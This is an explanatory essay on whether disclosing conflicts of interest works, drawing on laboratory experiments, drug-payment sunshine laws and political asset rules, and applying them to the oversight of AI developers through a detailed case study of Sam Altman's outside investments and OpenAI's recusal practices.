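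These figures understate how much readers discount a conflicted paper, because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a conflicted paper is worth 61 percent as much as an unconflicted one, and that 39 percent of papers have a conflict. A reader who does not know whether a paper has a conflict should value it at 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.85. Learning of a conflict lowers this to 0.61, a fall of 28 percent. The full discount is 39 percent, but the reader had already applied part of it to every paper. Readers therefore undervalue papers by independent researchers, and disclosure can correct this only if readers believe that people disclose honestly. Only 2 percent of the economists in the survey thought that their colleagues disclosed conflicts appropriately.

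The size of the stake made surprisingly little difference. Trust fell by 37 percent when an author had received $10,000 in consulting fees and by 44 percent when the fee was $1 million. This could be reasonable if, as Barrios and colleagues suspect, most bias comes from wanting to believe a conclusion rather than from reaching it for money. But disclosing the exact amount may do little to help readers judge how much to discount a conclusion.

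Economists were also more lenient about conflicts in their own field. After learning that a paper on financial trading was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, specialists in industrial organization, who study competition between companies, lowered their trust by 36 percent, while financial economists lowered theirs by only 15 percent. The competition specialists were more lenient than the financial economists about a paper on supermarket mergers by someone who had been an expert witness in a similar case. Inside knowledge might justify some leniency, but Barrios and colleagues think it more likely that researchers are reluctant to see bias in close colleagues.

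These findings are based on what people said about imaginary papers in a survey they knew was about conflicts of interest. The percentages also depend on how the researchers converted answers such as "somewhat" and "seriously" into numbers. Barrios and colleagues checked whether the discounts were justified by comparing them with evidence of actual bias. In one case, research by central-bank employees on their banks' own policies, trust fell by about as much as the researchers' model implied it should.

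The medical evidence suggests that how much readers should discount sponsored research depends heavily on the type of study. Across studies of all kinds, industry-sponsored research was 1.4 times as likely as other research to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. In observational studies, where researchers have many choices about which patients and measures to compare, the odds of a significant result were about 22 times as high with sponsorship. In randomized trials the difference was much smaller. A reader who distrusts all sponsored research equally will discount the trials too much and the observational studies far too little. This gives some support to Kesselheim and colleagues' concern about the doctors in their study, who marked down even the most rigorous industry trials.

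### Whether more realistic conditions would help

Defenders of disclosure can reasonably object that in many of the discouraging experiments, recipients met an adviser only once, learned little about how good the advice had been and could not punish a dishonest adviser. Disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, as in an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, or when recipients could have them punished, as in one by Church and Kuang. Cain and Banker cite work by Sah that found the same when advisers had strong professional norms about putting clients first.

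Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. If an adviser knows that a jar holds between $18 and $19 but suggests $25, the recipient will know the adviser lied after learning the true value, and a disclosed motive makes the adviser look even worse. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers narrow ranges, and many advisers went outside them. An adviser who knows only that the jar holds between $10 and $30 could suggest $25 in good faith. Cain and Banker think that most real advice is like this.

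Punishment was also unusually reliable in Church and Kuang's experiment. If a recipient chose to impose sanctions, every adviser who had given bad advice paid a penalty. Church and Kuang acknowledged that elsewhere it can be hard to tell biased advice from bad luck, so the threat of sanctions would be weaker.

Cain has an interest in this argument, having co-designed the coin-jar experiments it defends. The article's disclosure statement reports no conflicts of interest, which most journals would accept. Barrios and colleagues would call Cain's interest an academic conflict, and their respondents discounted papers with such conflicts by an average of 13 percent.

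Even if we don't discount the reply, it shows only that feedback and sanctions work poorly when nobody can identify bad advice. It does not show that one-off experiments are a good guide to long relationships in which people eventually learn the truth. The field studies fit this distinction fairly well. Institutional investors could compare analysts' recommendations with share prices for years, and they learned to discount the recommendations. The journal's reviewers rarely found out whether a paper was right, and they made no adjustment. Investors and reviewers also differ in other ways, including how much money they lose by being wrong, but feedback probably explains some of the contrast.

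### Overseers of AI developers

None of these studies tested regulators, company directors or legislators, so applying them to AI oversight requires inference. In training and experience, a regulator's technical staff resemble institutional investors and scientific reviewers more than home buyers. They will repeatedly read reports from the same few developers and evaluators, which should help them notice a conflict and remember an adviser who misled them.

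Recipients who know about a conflict may still not know how much to discount the advice. Suppose an evaluator's reports understate safeguard failure rates by an average of 4 percentage points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. A regulator who later learned the true rate in 100 cases could estimate the average bias with a standard error of 0.6 points. After four cases, the standard error would be 3 points, and the regulator could not confidently distinguish this evaluator from an unbiased one. Investors had thousands of recommendations to learn from, but an AI regulator may see only a handful of major evaluations a year, of models that differ from one another.

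Even those few cases may never produce a clear answer. If a model causes no visible harm after release, it may have been safe, or harm may have been avoided by luck. If users discover a dangerous flaw, the evaluator can plausibly say that no reasonable test would have found it. Cain and Banker expect disclosure to work badly under these conditions. Overseers also seldom have an independent estimate to compare with the developer's, whereas a home buyer can get a quote from another lender.

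Knowing the evaluator's fee would not solve this, so overseers might do better to ask how much freedom the evaluator and developer had to shape the results. Sponsorship made much less difference in randomized trials, which leave researchers fewer choices. A test whose method and passing score were fixed in advance may similarly deserve a smaller discount than an evaluator's overall judgement that a model is safe. Control over publication also matters. In the economists' survey, trust fell by 52 percent when a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12 percent when the company had waived that right. AI evaluators often depend on developers for access to models, so overseers should ask who could change the report before it was published.

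Expertise also carries a risk, because governments often recruit AI specialists from AI companies, and these specialists may be as lenient towards former colleagues as financial economists were towards theirs. They may also be more impressed by an evaluator who says "I used to build these systems, so I may be biased", as the men were by the surgeon.

The mortgage experiment suggests that requiring only some people to disclose creates another danger. If an outside evaluator had to state what the developer paid for a safety test, while the developer's own employees could publish their results without mentioning their salaries and shares, readers might trust the employees more, although the employees probably have the larger stake. A disclosure rule that covered both would avoid this. Hiring more evaluators would not necessarily help, because affiliated stock analysts exaggerated more when many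 analysts covered the same company.

Overseers could also stop relying on readers to judge how much to discount conflicted findings. John and colleagues suggest that journal editors send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods. This approach needs testing, and Graham (2025) calls for more research on conflict-of-interest policies other than disclosure. An AI regulator could similarly require a team with no ties to the developer to repeat the most important tests when a disclosed stake exceeds a certain size. The regulator's staff would then have a second result to compare with the first, which most of the recipients in these studies lacked.

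## Does having to disclose change what conflicted people do?

Overseers would not need to correct for conflicts of interest if people gave up their stakes to avoid disclosing them. The coin-jar and house experiments could not show whether this happens, because the researchers assigned each adviser a conflict, and the advisers chose only how far to exaggerate. Many real conflicts begin with a choice, as when a director invests in a competitor or a doctor accepts a drug company's dinner invitation.

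### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers this choice in *Nothing to Declare*. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. The person receiving the advice saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten.

In a first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the recipient guessed too high and $10 if the guess was too high by at least 100 dots. Advisers who had to disclose this gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 for those who did not, so disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had with the coin jars.

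In the next two experiments, advisers chose between earning $5 if the recipient guessed accurately and $10 if the recipient guessed at least 100 too high. The second experiment used 101 pairs from the Pittsburgh public. The third used 248 university alumni as advisers and added a group who could decide whether to disclose their choice. If an adviser in this group chose not to disclose, the researchers told the recipient.

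| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pittsburgh public** | | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | – |
| Average advice, dots above the truth | 62 | 8 | – |
| Recipients who guessed accurately | 14% | 35% | – |
| **University alumni** | | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average advice, dots above the truth | 57 | 23 | 32 |
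| Recipients who guessed accurately | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Among the alumni, mandatory disclosure improved the average advice because fewer advisers accepted a conflict. Those who did accept one were no more honest, overstating the number of dots by about 144 without disclosure and 146 with it. The share who accepted the conflict fell from 39 to 16 percent, which is enough to explain why the average overstatement fell from 57 dots to about 23. An overseer who learns that most of a developer's executives have sold their outside holdings therefore has no reason to be less concerned about one who has not.

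The Pittsburgh advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, and those who accepted it earned $3.33. About three quarters of the refusers gave an ethical reason, although people may prefer to give researchers an ethical reason for their decisions. The refusers gave up only about $1.50, and they received a different payment that rewarded accuracy. An executive who sells shares in a supplier may give up millions of dollars and gets no new reward for good judgement.

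Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. All 65 alumni in the voluntary group who refused the conflict disclosed that they had refused it, and, surprisingly, 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed that they had accepted. But recipients in the experiment always knew when an adviser had chosen to say nothing. Outside the laboratory, people often overlook silence. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that films released without a screening for critics earn more than films that get bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't guess why there are no reviews. A regulator that relied on voluntary declarations could address this by publishing the names of evaluators who declined to make them.

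### When the conflict cannot be avoided

In a later review, Sah noted that advisers are more likely to avoid a conflict if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. Often the duty to disclose comes after they have accepted the conflict, or the conflict is part of the job. In those cases, disclosure can make advice better or worse, depending on what the adviser's profession expects.

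*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of studies, with money at stake, on how disclosure affects advice. When ordinary research participants played the adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. With real financial and medical professionals as advisers, it usually reduced bias in both fields. Sah's explanation is that having to disclose reminds advisers of the norm for their situation. Most people think a doctor should put patients first, but many expect a financial adviser to look after their own interests. Professionals in both fields have usually learned that clients come first.

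The coin-jar results are limited evidence about experienced professionals. Students playing a guessing game for money had no professional norm to remember, so moral licensing may have affected them more than it would affect an auditor.

It is harder to say which norm disclosure would remind an AI evaluator of. Many evaluators come from machine learning, which has no equivalent of an accountant's or doctor's duty to a client. "Clients first" would also be the wrong norm when the evaluator's client is the developer, as it often is. A chief executive who discloses a stake to the board may be reminded of a duty to the company. That could protect the company from a bad contract, but it would not protect the public if the company wanted to release an unsafe model.

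### Penalties and reputations

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested whether a threat of punishment improves disclosure. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had $10 and could put any amount of it into an asset that doubled the money if the investor guessed a hidden number to within ten, and halved it otherwise. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, so honest advice was the midpoint, 38. The adviser earned more if the investor guessed higher, but only if the investor put some money in.

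Some investors could also commit in advance to punishing bad advice. An investor who did this and then lost money paid $1, and the adviser lost $2.50 if the advice had been off by more than ten.

| | Undisclosed, no penalty | Undisclosed, penalty possible | Disclosed, no penalty | Disclosed, penalty possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of advice from 38 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average error in investor's guess | 22 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
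| Investor's earnings | $9.30 | $10.20 | $11.20 | $13.40 |

Disclosure alone did not significantly change the advice, and neither did the possibility of a penalty when investors did not know about the conflict. Disclosure combined with a possible penalty halved the bias in the advice.

Disclosure at least did not backfire here, which Church and Kuang attribute to the investor's freedom to refuse. When no penalty was available, 22 percent of investors who knew about the conflict put nothing into the asset, and their advisers lost the bonus, while every investor who did not know put some money in. A board that can reject a contract has the same power over an executive who recommends it. An overseer has less power when it must decide about a model using the only evaluation available.

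The threat of punishment worked, although few investors carried it out. Only 15 percent of those who knew about the conflict chose to punish bad advice, so giving it cost an adviser about 38 cents on average. An adviser who persuaded the investor to guess 60 instead of 38 gained 88 cents, so exaggerating was still profitable. Advisers may have held back because they overestimated the risk of punishment or disliked the idea of it. Each adviser played only once, and people who learn from experience that penalties are rare might exaggerate more.

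Deck and Tracy studied a milder form of discipline, the loss of future business. Their 72 participants played 29 rounds. In each round, investors chose between two experts, heard the chosen expert's estimates for two jars of coins, picked a jar and rated the expert from one to five stars. An expert earned 75 cents from each investor who chose them and another 50 cents if the investor picked jar A. A rating one star higher than the other expert's raised the chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points, so experts had good reason to protect their ratings.

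When investors did not know about the experts' 50-cent bonus for jar A, experts showed no bias towards that jar. When the bonus was disclosed, experts valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Investors did not punish them for this, as average ratings were almost the same with and without disclosure. Investors who knew about the bonus were, if anything, more likely to pick jar A.

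Koch and Schmidt found the opposite when they gave advisers reputations to protect, but exaggeration was easier to detect in their experiment than in Deck and Tracy's, where investors learned the exact value only of the jar they had picked and an approximate value for the other. Deck and Tracy's experts also all had the same conflict, so investors could not switch to one without it. Competition between AI evaluators might fail in the same way if they all depend on developers' fees, but one evaluator with a different source of income could put pressure on the rest.

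Deck and Tracy caution that the conflict they studied was small, since experts earned most of their money by being chosen. An evaluator that hopes for a large contract from a developer may care much less about its own reputation with regulators.

### Drug companies' payments to doctors

The most field evidence on deterrence comes from laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. Doctors can avoid these conflicts by refusing a dinner or a speaking fee.

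In 2009, Massachusetts introduced one of the strictest laws requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims from 2006 to 2011 to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line, where the law did not apply. Prescriptions of branded drugs fell by 46–54 percent for statins, 50–56 percent for antidepressants and 31–32 percent for antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns from companies that pay* (2020).

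These effects are huge for a reporting requirement, and other research on the same law suggests a much smaller one. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) followed 5,730 doctors in five states and 262 drugs over four years, and also found a significant fall in brand-name prescribing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports that the fall was about 4 percent in their analysis of doctors at academic medical centers. The two teams studied different drugs and doctors, but that hardly seems enough to explain a tenfold difference, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any estimate of its size.

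Chao and Larkin found that prescribing changed before the state released any data. Patients and hospital managers could not yet have reacted to the payments, so some doctors had probably changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. This is evidence for deterrence, separate from any effect on people who read the disclosures.

*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) examined a national disclosure rule, using $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Average payments did not change significantly when the data went online. That may not mean disclosure failed, because companies and doctors had known about the rule since data collection began, and anyone it deterred might already have stopped.

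### Disclosure or a ban?

The Massachusetts law did more than publish payments. It also banned gifts and required companies to adopt a code of conduct, train their employees and carry out yearly compliance audits. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, compared it with weaker state laws:

| State | Smallest payment to be reported | What the public could see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
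| Massachusetts | $50 | Payments to named doctors, online | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Maine | $25 | Totals only | $1,000 plus legal fees |
| Minnesota | $100 | Data by email request | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| West Virginia | $100 | Totals only | None defined |

Cheng and colleagues found an effect only in Massachusetts, where they estimate that the law cut companies' travel payments to doctors by 44 percent. Earlier research they cite found negligible effects on branded prescribing in Maine and West Virginia. West Virginia's reports named no one, so doctors there had little to fear from them. Minnesota set higher fines than Massachusetts, but its data were hard to get and it barely enforced the law, so high fines alone do not seem to have been enough.

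The 44 percent figure is fragile because it comes from an indirect comparison of two states, based on four years of data from four companies. Cheng and colleagues had no payment data from before the Massachusetts law, so they compared the state with Maryland before and after the federal disclosure law of 2013. Travel payments fell further in Maryland, and they inferred that payments in Massachusetts had already fallen after the state's own law. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act on pharmaceutical companies' payments* (2024), compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states using data up to 2019. It found no significant change in travel payments, but the number of doctors receiving meals in the neighbouring states fell by about 890 a year relative to Massachusetts. The 2025 study found no significant effect on meals.

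None of this research can separate the effect of publicity from that of the gift ban. Another study that Cheng and colleagues cite found that gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. Supporters of structural remedies could therefore argue that the gift ban caused at least part of the Massachusetts result.

The federal law also had little effect when it began to cover payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists in 2021. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications by advanced practice providers*, compared 440,000 of them with about 810,000 doctors, whom the change did not affect. The generic share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more in the newly covered group than among the doctors, a difference Nadeem and colleagues consider too small to matter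 clinically. There may have been little to deter, because those who received payments got about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors, and 85 percent of their prescriptions were already generic.

### Large stakes are harder to deter

Sah and Loewenstein expected disclosure to deter people more strongly when the temptation was greater. They reasoned that a doctor loses little by admitting to a free calendar, but that an industry-funded holiday is both more tempting and more embarrassing to admit to.

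Most of the field evidence suggests that disclosure does little to restrain the doctors whose conflicts are most serious. Deck and Tracy cite a study of states with public disclosure in which payments fell for doctors who received less than $100 and rose for those who received more. In the national diabetes study, payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the Massachusetts doctors who received the most money did not significantly change their prescribing. More encouragingly, Chao and Larkin attribute the overall fall in brand-name prescribing mainly to the doctors who had prescribed the most brand-name drugs, but these were not necessarily the doctors who received the largest payments.

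The economists' survey in the previous section suggests a reason. Readers' trust in a paper fell only slightly further when its author's fee was a hundred times as large. If the size of a stake matters this little to reputation elsewhere, disclosure will persuade people to give up small stakes but not large ones.

### Overcaution, exit and evasion

Deterrence can go too far. In Massachusetts, prescriptions of generic drugs also fell, although less sharply. Generic manufacturers rarely pay doctors, so Guo and colleagues suspect that doctors were watching their own prescribing more closely. This may have prevented some unnecessary prescriptions, but in Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017), Manchanda warned that it "could be leading to underprescribing". An AI evaluator worried about seeming too close to a developer might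 similarly exaggerate a model's minor faults.

People can also avoid disclosure by leaving. Since 2003, candidates for India's parliament and state assemblies have had to publish their assets. In *Financial Disclosure and Political Selection*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig used differences in the timing of state elections to study the rule's effect, and found that incumbents became less likely to run again. Whether this was good for voters depends on whether those who left had been enriching themselves or were honest people who valued their privacy.

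The rule did not stop politicians from growing rich. In *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), the same three economists compared the published figures for winning candidates and runners-up, and found that winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. This may be an underestimate, because the declarations cover a candidate's spouse and dependants but not an adult son or a brother who might hold assets for them. Drug companies could avoid reporting more easily under the weaker state laws, since Minnesota and West Virginia did not require them to report a $90 dinner.

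The US STOCK Act of 2012 requires members of Congress to report share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. It is the closest precedent for officials who trade in companies they oversee, but the evidence on whether it deterred anyone is weak. *Do Senators and House Members Beat the Stock Market?* (Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that lawmakers' trades after the Act beat the market. But *Capitol Losses* (Eggers and Hainmueller, 2013) found that members' portfolios had done worse than the market between 2004 and 2008, before the Act, so the later result does not show that the Act stopped profitable insider trading. The usual fee for a late report is $200, which is unlikely to worry someone trading tens of thousands of dollars in shares.

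### Which stakes in AI could people give up?

Disclosure is most likely to deter a conflict when the person can avoid the stake, knows about the duty in advance, and expects someone who matters to read the disclosure and act on it. Suppose giving up a stake would cost someone G, keeping it would cost them L if an overseer objected, and the chance of an objection is p. If they care only about money, they will give up the stake when pL is greater than G.

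G is the cost of giving up the stake, which can be much less than the stake's value. For example, a government adviser with $200,000 of shares in a listed chipmaker could sell them today and buy an index fund, and might lose $5,000 in tax and fees. If the chance of an objection is 10 percent, the adviser will sell as long as an objection would cost more than $50,000, and losing the job might well cost that much. A founder with $200 million of shares in a private company, who could sell only at a 30 percent discount, would lose $60 million. At the same 10 percent chance, the founder would sell only if an objection would cost more than $600 million, and embarrassment alone will rarely cost that much.

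Most founders also acquired their stakes before anyone asked them to disclose such holdings, so a new rule can only deter future investments. An AI executive considering a share in a new chip or energy company has no stake to sell yet, and would give up only the expected profit by declining. Disclosure rules are therefore more likely to prevent new conflicts than to unwind old ones. People who already hold stakes that are hard to sell can still stay out of particular decisions, as Sam Altman did over Helion.

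Advisers with investment portfolios meet more of the conditions. They usually learn about the disclosure rules before taking the job, they can sell listed shares quickly, and US officials can be prosecuted for taking part in a matter in which they have a financial stake. Venture capitalists are a harder case because they may hold stakes in hundreds of private companies. Their easiest way to avoid the conflict is to decline the job. Whether this hurts the government depends on who takes the job instead. A waiver weakens deterrence because it lets the adviser keep both the stake and the job, so candidates who expect one have little reason to sell beforehand.

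The most important conflict in AI may be the one that disclosure is least able to deter. A developer earns money by releasing models and also decides whether they are safe enough to release. It cannot give up that financial interest without leaving the business, and everyone already knows about it. Its executives are in the same position as the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, who could not refuse the conflict and gave worse advice when they disclosed it.

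Even so, a developer can avoid some of its staff's conflicts of interest. It does not have to pay the head of safety testing a bonus that depends on the launch date, or let the product team decide whether the testers keep their jobs. If it had to publish how it pays the people who approve a release, it could fairly easily remove such arrangements before an overseer saw them. The company would still profit from an early release, but the testers would have less reason to conclude that the model was ready.

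## Do executives' disclosed holdings reach someone who can act on them?

Disclosing an executive's holdings can still help if the information reaches someone who can block a deal, order a recusal or dismiss the executive. This is true even when readers cannot judge how far to discount the executive's advice and the executive is too rich to be embarrassed into selling the holdings. OpenAI is the best test of this among AI developers, because a lawsuit, newspaper investigations and two groups of officials have put much of its leaders' outside wealth on record.

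Court exhibits and official letters are the strongest evidence. Sworn testimony comes from people with a lot to lose. For much of what happened inside the company, the only source is the Wall Street Journal, which relied partly on people it did not name.

### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fan and Nguyen). It gave no examples and did not mention his investments. In a press report, *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, Jin and Clark (2026) write that some of the directors who fired him felt they knew too little about his startup holdings to tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI.

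Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024), in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, valued the holdings Altman controlled in early 2024 at at least $2.8 billion. By his own estimate, he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies. He had also borrowed from JPMorgan to invest more.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in young AI companies. Filings showed that he owned more than 75 percent of it, according to Fortune's *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024), while OpenAI said that he had put in no money and would not profit. Even if he stood to earn nothing, directors would want to know that he controlled a fund that backed companies in their own industry. A filing of March 29, 2024 transferred control to Ian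 Hathaway, a partner at the fund, after weeks of press attention, although OpenAI said it had always meant Altman's ownership to be temporary.

The directors used the strongest remedy available to any overseer in this case when they removed Altman, but the removal lasted only five days. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. Many of those employees also had a financial stake in the company. The board had further weakened its position by acting on what it had not been told, because it could not point employees to a particular deal that had cost OpenAI money.

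### The claim to hold no equity

In May 2023, six months before his dismissal, Altman told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he said. His salary was $66,000 in 2024. He has since confirmed that he holds no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator, as Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

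Altman's statement that he owned no OpenAI shares was close to accurate, but it was a poor guide to what he stood to gain. By then he had invested $375 million in Helion, a fusion company. He later testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. A senator who heard the statement could easily have concluded that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's decisions.

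Owning no shares in OpenAI removes Altman's temptation to release a model early to raise the share price, but not his temptation to favour companies in which he does own shares. Republican state attorneys general argued in May 2026 that his lack of shares makes matters worse, because his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's. Altman has also come to regret the arrangement, and told Vanity Fair that it had turned into a "big trust-destroying thing".

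Giving Altman an ordinary amount of OpenAI equity would not remove his conflict of interest. He owns about a third of Helion. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million and Helion's value rose by the same amount. His Helion shares would gain about $33 million, while a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would lose only $5 million. The gain and loss would cancel out only if he owned the same percentage of both companies.

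### What came out at the trial

Most of the precise figures come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of using his donations to build a nonprofit and then turning it into a business to enrich themselves.

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Brockman had testified the week before that he too had invested in companies with major OpenAI partnerships, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The table shows the most important stakes.

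| Company | Altman's stake | Brockman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion | Yes, size not reported | Agreements on future power |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | – | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | – | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Yes, size not reported | $10 billion computing deal |
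| CoreWeave (data centers) | – | Yes, size not reported | Major partnership |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | – | $200 million data deal |

The size of a deal is a poor measure of the size of the conflict. The largest contract in the table is with Cerebras, where Altman has his smallest stake. A 10 percent rise in Cerebras's value would earn him about $320,000, while the same rise at Helion would earn him $165 million. An overseer therefore needs to know how much an executive owns, but the public still doesn't know the size of Brockman's outside stakes.

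Brockman also revealed that in 2017 Altman had given him a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's personal investments. Brockman still held a percentage of it in 2026. He had chaired OpenAI's board until the day it fired Altman, so he had a share in Altman's portfolio while leading the board that oversaw Altman, some of whose members were worried about that portfolio.

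Musk, then a director with the power to object, learned of this conflict in 2017. Altman mentioned the arrangement to the head of Musk's family office, who warned Musk by email that Brockman might now have "greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Brockman testified that he and Altman disclosed the stake when Musk asked. Musk's knowledge of the conflict had no visible consequence until his lawyers read the emails out in court nine years later.

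### Helion and the limits of recusal

The board that took over after Altman's return set up the audit committee and strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not publish the policy's details or the committee's findings. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board announced in March 2024, found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board led to his firing.

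Helion was the hardest known test of the new system. According to Journal reporting relayed in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a funding round for Helion, which was short of cash and behind on its technical promises. The round would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. Altman's shares would have been worth roughly $10.7 billion, before allowing for any newly issued shares, giving him a paper gain of about $9 billion, or 18 times what OpenAI would have spent.

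OpenAI's decision not to invest in Helion is the best evidence that its safeguards worked, stronger than anyone's testimony about them. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and the company did not overrule them to please its chief executive. It is less clear whether the audit committee was responsible, because OpenAI has not explained who made the decision or why.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has also defended Altman's conduct, testifying that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026). Taylor was also vouching for his own board's oversight. But some shareholders have privately suggested him as Altman's replacement, so Taylor had no obvious personal reason to protect Altman.

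Altman testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he stepped aside where appropriate, as The Mendocino Voice reported. He did not sign OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides." He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies explored a larger deal. A Helion spokesperson confirmed the recusal to GeekWire. Altman pointed out in court that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion.

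Asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he could still suggest Helion to the board, vouch for it and propose the investment. US officials work under a stricter rule, because the federal conflict-of-interest statute counts recommending and advising as taking part. An official who owned a third of a power company and urged an agency to buy from it would still have taken part, even if they left before the vote.

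The Reddit deal stretched the word "recusal" further. Altman took part in the negotiations while holding a large stake in Reddit. He said that the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him there because he had the most context. He also said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Those are real safeguards, and there may have been good reasons to use him. But a board that approves terms negotiated by a conflicted executive starts from the executive's number, much like the directors in the earlier example of the computing contract.

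An executive's recusal may not free the remaining people to speak openly, either. Some OpenAI employees avoided an internal channel for discussing the Helion investment because they feared that their messages would end up in court. The people best able to explain what was wrong with the deal were therefore reluctant to write it down. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a newsletter summary of the same reporting, describes some employees and board members as "unaware of or uncomfortable with" Altman's proposals. This is too loosely worded to show that any director was not told about them, but it does not fit easily with Taylor's account.

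Altman also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while the group was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank invested in Helion, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally. No recusal inside OpenAI could have addressed this conflict, because the decision was SoftBank's. SoftBank may simply have liked Helion, but it also had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy.

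Altman can also profit from decisions he stays out of. After declining to invest in Helion, OpenAI agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of the company's power by 2035. Altman said he knew of an agreement in March 2026 but not its details. Helion has since cited the power contract to prospective investors. In April it was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, which would make Altman's shares worth about $4.6 billion.

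In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space about OpenAI buying the company or taking a controlling stake. His family office had already invested in Stoke, which the Journal was the first to report. After its reporters began asking questions, people close to OpenAI told them that the talks were no longer active. The talks may have ended for other reasons, since Altman had publicly called data centers in space "ridiculous" that February.

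### Who received the information, and what they did

The Journal's April article led quickly to official letters. On May 8, 2026, about three weeks after it appeared, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. Comer asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or another officer responsible for the audit committee. He also requested, by May 22, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and conflict-of-interest policies. The Decoder overstated the letter when it reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony.

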